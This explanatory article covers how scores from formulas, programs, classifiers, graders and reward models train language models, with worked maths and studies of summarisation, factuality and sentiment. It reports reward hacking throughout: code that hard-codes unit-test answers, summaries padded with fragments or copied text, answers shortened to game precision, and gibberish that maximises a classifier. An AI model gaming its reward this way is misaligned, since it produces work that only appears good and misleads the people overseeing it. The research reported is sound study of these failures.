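# Classifiers and Scoring Functions as Training Rewards for Language Models

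## How a score can train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing. Many then train it further on a score. The model writes complete outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The number can come from a formula that counts matching words, a program that runs the model's code, a text classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks this way to write headlines, translate German and caption images. Developers now use the same basic method to train models to solve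 mathematical and programming problems.

### Tokens and whole outputs

Write x for the prompt and y for one complete output, or sequence. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system on rewards, calls the model in training the policy and writes it π. The policy gives a whole sequence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

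π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model gives a probability distribution over sequences as well as over next tokens, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a sequence with probability 0.01. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

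Imitation training works on the terms of that sum one at a time, raising the probability of each token in a human-written text given the tokens before it. It never evaluates a finished output from the model, and Ranzato and colleagues identified two problems that result. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model continues human-written text in training but its own text in use, so early mistakes lead it into text unlike any it was trained on. The second is that the training objective applies to individual words, while people judge the whole text.

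The mismatch matters because some errors are worse than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that imitation does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the less apt of two synonyms. Imitation also pushes the model to give some probability to every human example, including the bad ones. Choosing better texts to imitate helps, but imitation still has no term for properties of a whole sequence, such as containing no invented facts or reaching the right answer.

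### Four kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers in this line of work are formulas. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2 and BLEU. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the adjacent word pairs in a human-written reference text also appear in the output. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences appear in the reference, and it penalises short outputs.

A program can compute the score by checking the output or running it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several such programs: one checks that an answer matches the correct string exactly, another tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and a third runs generated code and accepts it only if it passes every test case. Such programs need to find the final answer among the reasoning that leads up to it. The reward therefore often has two terms, one for the correct answer and one for the required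 format, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Formulas and programs are both scoring functions, which people write by hand.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability p that a text has some property. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one on Amazon reviews to recognise positive sentiment and used its log odds, log(p/(1−p)), as the reward instead of p. Log odds have no upper limit. A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, 0.99 gives 4.6 and 0.999 gives 6.9. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore raises the reward about as much as going from 0.9 to 0.99, though few readers would notice the difference in the text.

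A grader is a language model that judges an output against a question, a rule or a rubric (a list of criteria). The simplest graders answer yes or no. In *Selective Prediction*, a small Llama model is given the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and judges whether the policy's answer is right. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent, uses a more elaborate grader. It marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the reward is the mean mark times five. For part of the data, a program also scores correctness as either 0 or 25. The developers weight the grader's score and the program's score nine to one, and they say the program restrains the policy from exploiting the grader.

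### Reward models, and why people use other scorers

A reward model is a learned scorer too, but it learns from comparisons. People see two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the best, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, assumes that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

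P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))

If two texts have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward model's score has no natural zero. If a classifier is well calibrated, though, its output has a meaning on its own, because about nine in ten of the texts to which it gives 0.9 have the property.

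The bigger difference is that a developer building a classifier must name a property and find examples with and without it, while comparisons let people express a preference that nobody has managed to define. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons partly because their early labellers could not give consistent absolute ratings.

When the goal can be stated in advance, though, the flexibility of human judgement adds little. Human judgement is also slow and expensive, especially when the judge must be an expert, such as the physician reviewing a drafted clinical note in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026). Training also requires scores for far more outputs than people can read. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million outputs in a training run, but used 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. A reward model can score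 the outputs people haven't judged by generalising from the human labels, but somebody must still collect those labels, and more are needed when the policy drifts away from the outputs that the labellers saw.

People also disagree. When choosing among four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers on Ziegler's team agreed with each other about 60% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries. A unit test gives the same result on the same code every time, provided the code behaves the same way. A grader is nearly as consistent if its operators fix its settings and hardware. A consistent scorer can still be inaccurate, because it also repeats its mistakes.

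In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) makes a practical distinction between training against a learned judge and training against a program. Rubrics extend the second approach to work that no program can check. They split quality into criteria that people can read and argue about, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the result depends heavily on the model that applies them.

All these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective, r\*, minus the proxy's score for the same output. Human preference labels do not close the gap either. Lambert observes that paid labellers in a controlled setting are standing in for the eventual users.

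### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The obstacle is that most scorers offer no slope to follow. A unit test passes or fails, and no calculus can run backwards through it to the model's parameters. The policy's own probabilities do have slopes, however, and those suffice. Write ∇ for the direction in parameter space that most increases a quantity. The average score is the sum over all outputs of π(y|x) × R(x,y), and because ∇π equals π × ∇log π, its slope is

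∇J = average over sampled y of R(x,y) × ∇log π(y|x)

The scorer enters only as a number, and the average runs over outputs that the policy itself writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. This estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is called REINFORCE. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, derive the versions now in use from it. In practice one round goes like this:

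1. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt.
2. The scorer gives each output a number.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, commonly the mean score of the group. The remainder is the output's advantage.
4. It adjusts the parameters slightly, raising the log probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowering it in outputs with a negative one.

The next round samples from the updated policy. Suppose the prompt is "She opened the letter and", the scorer is a classifier for cheerful text, and the policy writes four continuations with a mean score of 0.5.

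| Continuation | Score | Advantage | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| laughed with delight | 0.9 | +0.4 | more likely |
| smiled a little | 0.6 | +0.1 | slightly more likely |
| put it on the table | 0.3 | −0.2 | less likely |
| began to cry | 0.2 | −0.3 | less likely still |

Without the baseline, all four numbers would be positive, and the update would push up the probability of even the crying. Over enough samples this would not matter. Probabilities must sum to one, so outputs pushed up more strongly would gain at the expense of the rest, and Han and Hu show that a baseline independent of the output leaves the average update unchanged. With only four samples, however, the update is much noisier without the baseline. The group mean is not strictly independent of the output, because it includes the output's own score. Using the mean of the other three outputs' scores instead gives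 advantages of +0.53, +0.13, −0.27 and −0.40. These are the original advantages multiplied by 4/3, a factor that can be offset by changing the size of the training step.

The update depends only on relative scores, so if all four continuations had scored 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change. The same happens when the policy fails a math problem on every attempt.

Every token in an output gets the same credit. In the first continuation, "with" and "delight" both receive +0.4, although "with" did nothing to make the text cheerful. Over many rounds, "with" will also appear in gloomy outputs, so its positive and negative credits will roughly cancel, while the credit for "delight" adds up. This process is slow and imperfect, and it also reinforces habits that merely tend to accompany high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this difficulty,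 known as credit assignment, as an open research problem for long outputs.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the update is almost the same as in imitation training, except that the model imitates its own word and the update is multiplied by the advantage. Training therefore makes the policy's better outputs more likely and its worse ones less likely. Because the policy learns from its own outputs, it needs a decent starting point. When Ranzato and colleagues ran plain REINFORCE from a random network, it never converged, because a random policy choosing from some ten thousand words almost never writes anything worth reinforcing. They started from an imitation-trained model instead, as developers still do.

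Later work often uses two refinements. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several steps on each batch of outputs and stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved a set proportion from its starting value. It usually also trains a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit on changes but drops the second network. It calculates the advantage from the group as above, then divides it by the group's standard deviation, which turns +0.4 into about +1.46 in this example.

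### The KL penalty

Left alone, a policy can move a long way from ordinary language in search of a higher score. Ziegler and colleagues expected unrestrained training on their sentiment classifier to produce incoherent text. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. With r for the scorer's number, ρ for the reference model and β for the price, the reward becomes

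R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

An output that is equally probable under the policy and the reference model incurs no penalty. If the policy makes an output ten times as probable as it is under the reference model, the penalty is 2.3β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.23, more than half the advantage of the best continuation in the example. An output that the policy has made rarer gets a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty is β times the divergence, which is never negative. An exact formula gives the policy that best balances score against penalty, but β is harder to choose precisely. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the distance near a target.

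Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty for two purposes. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable, and it helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. Many developers now omit the penalty when a program supplies the reward. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but they warn that omitting it is riskier when the scorer is a reward model or a grader.

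### Uses without reinforcement learning

A scorer can also shape a model through its training data. A developer can score a collection of texts and discard the lowest-scoring ones before ordinary imitation training. Or the developer can keep all the texts, label each one according to its score, train the model on the labeled texts, and later prompt it with the label for the kind of text they want.

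Best-of-n sampling does not change the model. The model writes n outputs, and the user receives the one with the highest score, which in the example is the laughter at 0.9. Each request therefore takes n times as much generation. Lambert notes that this typically moves the outputs much less from the reference model than PPO does. It still selects for the scorer's mistakes, since an output that the scorer overrates is more likely to be chosen.

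### Exploitation and narrowing

Proxy exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that fail to advance, or that harm, the goal it stands for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models wrote code that hard-coded the answers to unit tests. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple case to show that this can happen even when the scorer is accurate overall. Suppose the starting model writes a bad output once in a hundred times, and a grader correctly scores every good output 0 but gives bad outputs +1 instead of −1. The grader's mean squared error on typical outputs is only 0.04, and a spot check of a few dozen outputs would probably find no errors. Yet training against this grader pushes the policy towards bad outputs, because they score highest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based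 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a milder version in practice. With weak graders, the training reward kept rising while the scores from a stronger panel of graders levelled off.

A model loses diversity when its outputs narrow to fewer topics, phrasings or solutions. This can happen even if the scorer makes no mistakes, because an average score doesn't measure variety. In the letter example, the four continuations average 0.5, but a policy that always wrote "laughed with delight" would average 0.9.

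## Summaries rewarded for word overlap, for support in the source and for human approval

A good summary is accurate, covers the main points and reads well. Researchers have trained summarisers on three proxies for those qualities: a formula that counts words shared with a human-written summary, a classifier that classifies whether the article supports the summary, and a reward model that predicts which summary people would choose. Because the task is the same, the behaviours summarisers learned from each reward are fairly easy to compare.

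### Word overlap

ROUGE-2, which looks for the reference's word pairs in the output, is one of a family of formulas. For sequences of N words, the general version measures recall:

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences found in both texts) / (N-word sequences in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "bad weather has grounded the solar plane", which has seven words and six adjacent pairs.

| Output | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
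|---|---|---|---|---|
| the solar plane has grounded bad weather | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| storms keep the aircraft on the ground | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The first output says the plane grounded the weather, yet it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The second is an accurate paraphrase, but its only match is one "the", since the reference doesn't contain a second. Some variants reduce the problem. Reducing words to their stems lets "ground" match "grounded", which raises the paraphrase's score to 0.29. ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It lowers the first output's score to 0.43 but, without stemming, leaves the paraphrase at 0.14.

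BLEU measures precision instead, dividing the matches by the number of sequences in the output. With p₁ for the precision of single words, p₂ for pairs and so on, the usual form is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. An output consisting only of "the solar plane" has perfect precision for every sequence it contains, but it has three words to the reference's seven, so B reduces its score by a factor of 0.26. The nonsense sentence has precisions of 1, 0.67, 0.2 and 0, so its BLEU score is zero, although a version that stops at three-word sequences gives it 0.51. Many programs adjust zero counts slightly so that a single zero precision does not make the whole score zero.

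### Early training on overlap

Ranzato and colleagues introduced the reward gradually, first applying reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each output, then extending it backwards until it covered the whole text. Headlines improved from 13.0 to 16.2 on ROUGE-2, and translations from 17.7 to 20.7 on BLEU (both on a scale of 0 to 100). Much of the gain was specific to the metric used as the reward. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the imitation model's 8.2. Training on BLEU raised both scores, BLEU to 9.3 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1.

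In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. The model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing its most probable word, and training reinforced the sampled summary if it scored higher. They compared three models: one trained only to imitate human summaries, one trained further on the reward alone, and one trained further on a weighted mixture of reward and imitation. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

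| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. One of its summaries, about a Formula 1 race, ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary, written in intact sentences, scored 41.6. Fragments like these add a few matching words, and ROUGE does not measure grammar. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

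The mixture worked because its imitation term kept rewarding fluent text, much as a KL penalty does. It scored somewhat lower on ROUGE than the model trained on ROUGE alone, but higher than plain imitation on both human ratings. The paper's abstract first reports a ROUGE score of 41.16, which belongs to the model that people found least readable, and then cites the human ratings of the mixed model.

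### How much of the gain came from the reward

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the policy learned from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with a German–English translation model that started at 30.31 BLEU. Training with BLEU as the reward raised its score to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, it reached 30.72.

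Their explanation is that the policy mostly samples words to which it already gives high probability, so with only a few samples in each context, most updates from a constant positive reward make those words even more likely. The output probabilities become more peaked, which can raise BLEU by itself. In the run with the real reward, average entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82, an early measurement of lost diversity. Simulations also suggested that the method could rarely move the correct word to first place unless the model already ranked it second.

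Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test and got a different result. They started with two models, one already trained on translated TED talks and one trained on other text, and rewarded both for translating TED talks. The first had little left to learn and gained at most half a point. The second rose from 20.4 BLEU to 22.6 with plain policy-gradient training, to 24.5 with a baseline subtracted, and to 27.1 with a method that compares several samples for each sentence. A constant reward gave no notable improvement. The two studies are reasonably consistent if the reward matters mainly when the policy has something new to learn. When gains are a fraction of a point, as in the test by Choshen and colleagues, sharpening alone can account for them.

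### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU as a reward to train a chatbot, with some success, despite these results and others showing that it tracks human judgement poorly. They first checked how often BLEU picks the same answer as a person, using 889 pairs of chatbot replies that users had compared. The prompts had no reference answers, so the team had other language models write some. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

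The quality of the reference greatly affects agreement. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the replies, gave 69.5%.

The team trained the models using GRPO, with groups of eight outputs, on 5,000 prompts on which the starting models scored worst. They compared BLEU with a reward model, imitation of the same references and, for two of the models, random rewards. The figures are averages over four benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers.

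| Starting model | Before | Imitation | BLEU | Reward model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 | not tested |

The random-reward column addresses Choshen and colleagues' objection. Random rewards, which sharpen the policy without giving it information, did little for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so BLEU was providing real guidance.

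Training on BLEU once produced broken sentences, and Chang and colleagues credit its success here to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting model is probably the most important. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, and a modern model asked for eight answers writes eight fairly fluent ones. Scrambled sentences like the one about the solar plane hardly ever appear among them, so BLEU's failure to penalize such sentences rarely matters. BLEU only has to rank ordinary answers against each other, and word overlap captures some useful differences between them. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The better reply scores higher because it matches the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion.

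The references also supply much of the judgement that a reward model would otherwise have to learn, because a person or a stronger model has already decided what a good answer contains. Word overlap stops being a reliable reward when good answers vary in wording. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

The evidence from human readers is thin. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second reader may well have preferred the answers from the model trained with the reward model slightly more often. Training was also short, with a single pass through 5,000 prompts, and a longer run would give the policy more chance to find answers that BLEU scores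 too highly.

The BLEU-trained Qwen models opened 27% (7B) and 52% (3B) of their replies with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain it. Models trained on the reward model opened with "Sure!" instead, in 35% (7B) and 71% (3B) of replies. Since "Certainly!" should not raise BLEU scores, the team suspects that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from earlier training. If so, training can make outputs more uniform in ways that the reward does not encourage.

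### Support in the source

An entailment classifier can score a summary without a reference text. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. The classifier estimates the probability p that the article entails the summary. It should accept "storms keep the aircraft on the ground" and reject a summary that says the plane grounded the weather. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) described an earlier system that added an entailment reward to ROUGE and improved on ROUGE alone.

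Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, made entailment the main reward. With ρ for the imitation-trained summariser that served as the reference model, the policy π received

R = (1 − α) log p + α log(ρ(y|x)/π(y|x))

The first term, log p, has a ceiling. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.6 to log p, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, so the policy gains almost nothing from increasing p once it is already high. A log-odds reward would have kept growing. The second term is a KL penalty, which the team tried at weights of α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, with different sampling temperatures.

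The method was tested on XSum, a collection of BBC articles where each article's opening sentence is the reference summary for the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Human raters found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported by the article. A model that imitates such summaries learns to add unsupported detail, and ROUGE would reward it for matching the references.

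With the entailment reward and the light penalty, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries from the largest summariser, which has 11 billion parameters, up from 63.9% under imitation. Raters accepted far fewer summaries, but their figure rose by nearly as much, from 27.3% to 56.6%. Gains on a proxy do not usually carry over so fully, though the raters read only 100 summaries from each model. Using the same classifier to remove unsupported examples before imitation training raised the raters' figure only to 31.3%.

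Raters still found 39 of the best model's 100 summaries unsupported, by majority vote. Most of the errors were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article didn't mention. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so the policy could not learn to avoid them from its scores. The classifier may have absorbed similar facts in its own training.

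The policy's summaries also became less specific, and their average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. The team examined 60 cases where the classifier's judgment of a summary changed between successive points in training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Both changes make a summary less likely to contain an unsupported claim, but also less informative.

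Readers did not seem to mind the shorter summaries. They judged that 78.0% of those from the lightly restrained model captured the important information, compared with 61.6% under imitation, and found them more concise. The model trained with the heavier penalty wrote longer summaries, at 20.1 tokens, but scored lower on support (39.0%) and importance (70.6%). A one-sentence summary has room for little beyond the main event, so omitting a place or a date loses little important information. With the same training settings, a summariser with 220 million parameters left out much more, and its summaries were half the length of the reference summaries. The team thinks larger models are less prone to this, partly because their reference models give a lower probability to uninformative summaries.

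On a set of Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues also compared their model with one that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The entailment classifier used to train Roit's model accepted 99.4% of that model's summaries and 94.6% of the other's. This test favours Roit's model, but that model also scored higher on a separate metric based on questions and answers, 77.6 to 74.2. The model trained on human comparisons wrote longer summaries, 37 tokens against 27. No human raters compared the two models' summaries.

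### Factual answers without a source text

Recent work applies similar rewards to long answers to open questions, where no single article is enough to check the facts. A grader splits the answer into claims and checks each one against search results. If F of the T claims have support, the factual precision is F/T. A model can score well on this measure by saying less. An answer made up of one supported claim scores 1, the same as an answer made up of fifty, and is much easier to write.

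Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward to counter this. Badly formatted answers receive −1, and all others receive

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a grader prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The team saw the need for the third term when an early model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and listed many correct facts about immigration law. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a separate grader, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

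| Terms in the reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

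The table shows that training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims. It doesn't show the much shorter answers that Chen and colleagues say resulted from training on factuality alone. One likely reason for the increase is the 1 they added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single true claim scores 0.5, ten true claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so the "precision" term already rewards detail. Relevance fell, and the explicit detail term lowered it further by rewarding general facts that were true but beside the point. Adding the relevance term reversed most of the decline, but a larger weight on detail lowered relevance again.

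A model can exploit a factuality reward by saying less or by saying more, depending on small choices in the formula. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found both in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where they rebuilt five training methods and compared them on one starting model. In their version of Chen's method, 36% of biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. KnowRL awards 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering earns more on average than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The published KnowRL model declined to answer most of a set of hard factual questions, and its score went up because the metric leaves out refusals. A model trained with a third method, on short factual answers, gave one-word replies to requests for long answers.

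On the shared tests, none of the five methods significantly improved on the untrained model, apart from two results on long answers. This weakens the case for factuality rewards in general, but it is less evidence against Chen's, because Amatya and colleagues gave that method only a tenth of the published amount of training and the reward stayed flat throughout. They also criticise the usual tests for giving credit to irrelevant claims, as the rewards do. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

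Other designers have added different terms. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a preference-trained reward model for readability and a penalty for excessive length. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reward of +1 for each reasoning sentence that the source supports and −1 for each that it does not. The policy learned to write correct sentences that added nothing, so the designers introduced a penalty that compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one. For comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing reward, which penalises an answer for any factual error. Adding true claims then brings no extra reward, which removes the incentive to pad, but a single false claim forfeits the whole reward, so the policy is still pushed towards short answers.

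A summary that copies its source can also be faithful without being useful. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), policies exploit faithfulness rewards by copying text from their sources, and the common defences only shift the exploitation elsewhere. Copied text is nearly always supported by the source, so a classifier is unlikely to give it a low score, and people rewarded it too.

### Human comparisons

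Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They kept collecting human choices for the reward model as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. It did so 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. The copying was somewhat selective. The policy began its summary with the article's first three words for 78% of news articles overall, but for only 1% of those that opened with a preamble such as "Fully charged:". The untrained model also skipped preambles, so this behavior may not have come from the reward.

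Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that imitated the reference summaries. When they trained that imitation model with the same human reward, it copied far less, 6% and 30% of the time, and 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences incorrectly when it rephrased. For an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the untrained model wrote that bad weather had grounded the plane for two weeks, while the copying model reproduced a sentence with the correct figure, two and a half weeks.

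The team told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and did not mention copying, so a policy that copied was meeting the stated criteria. But accuracy alone doesn't easily explain why labellers rejected the human-written reference summaries so often. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text, because that is a much faster way to confirm accuracy than reading the article.

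The team also showed labellers the first three sentences of each source, unedited, and the results support that suspicion. Labellers preferred these sentences to the human references 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail, and to the trained policy's summaries 55% and 60% of the time, respectively. Training had not optimised those sentences for approval, and even a reward model that predicted the labellers perfectly would have favoured copying, so the labels themselves were at least partly at fault.

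ROUGE and the labellers ranked the models differently. On CNN/Daily Mail, the copying model averaged 28.7 across three versions of ROUGE, compared with 31.1 for plain imitation and 31.6 for imitation followed by training on the human reward. Labellers preferred the copying model to both, by 80% to 20% and 74% to 26% respectively. Neither ranking settles which summaries were best. ROUGE scores summaries by their resemblance to the references, and the labellers who judged the final summaries came from the same pool that supplied the training choices, so if they valued the wrong thing during training, they would value it again in the evaluation.

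Closer supervision might have caught the problem. On TL;DR, the labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. Because the team collected labels continuously during training, it often discovered poor labelling only after the run had finished.

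## Stories rewarded by a sentiment classifier

Readers can't check a story against a source as they can check a summary against its article. Many different continuations of the same opening may also be equally good, so a scorer for stories has to measure something looser, such as mood. In the 2019 project that produced the summarisers that copied from their articles, Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. In part of this work, they used a sentiment classifier instead of human labellers. Because they could compute the classifier's score for any text, they could estimate how close training came to the best possible policy, which is much harder when the true reward is a human opinion.

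### The mock sentiment experiment

A small classifier, trained on Amazon reviews that were half positive and half negative, estimated the probability p that a review was positive. The reward was the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The policy was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, already fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, it generated 24 more, and the classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together.

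In the main test, the team adjusted the KL penalty to keep the policy about 8 nats from the reference model. (A nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms.) Over 24 tokens, this means a typical token in the policy's output is about 1.4 times as probable as under the reference model. These factors multiply, so a typical whole continuation is about 3,000 times as probable.

The team then acted as if they could not see the classifier's scores. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest score, and the team trained a reward model on those picks and the policy on the reward model. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the policy scored nearly as well on the original classifier as one trained on it directly. Early in a run, the reward model sometimes sped up progress. These results show roughly how many comparisons it takes to replace a known score.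 The estimate is probably too low for a score this complicated, because the simulated labeller never made a mistake and real labellers often disagreed.

Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote gibberish. All six samples printed in the paper, two for each of three openings, read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more widely. The resulting gibberish was more varied, but often repeated the phrase "Love this ride". Both policies had a mean score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive according to the classifier. The classifier had learned from reviews that people wrote, so its training had not prepared it for such strings.

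A programming error in the same project also illustrates the effect of the KL penalty. While the team was training a policy on human choices about sentiment, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still keeping the policy close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

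### From reviews to novels

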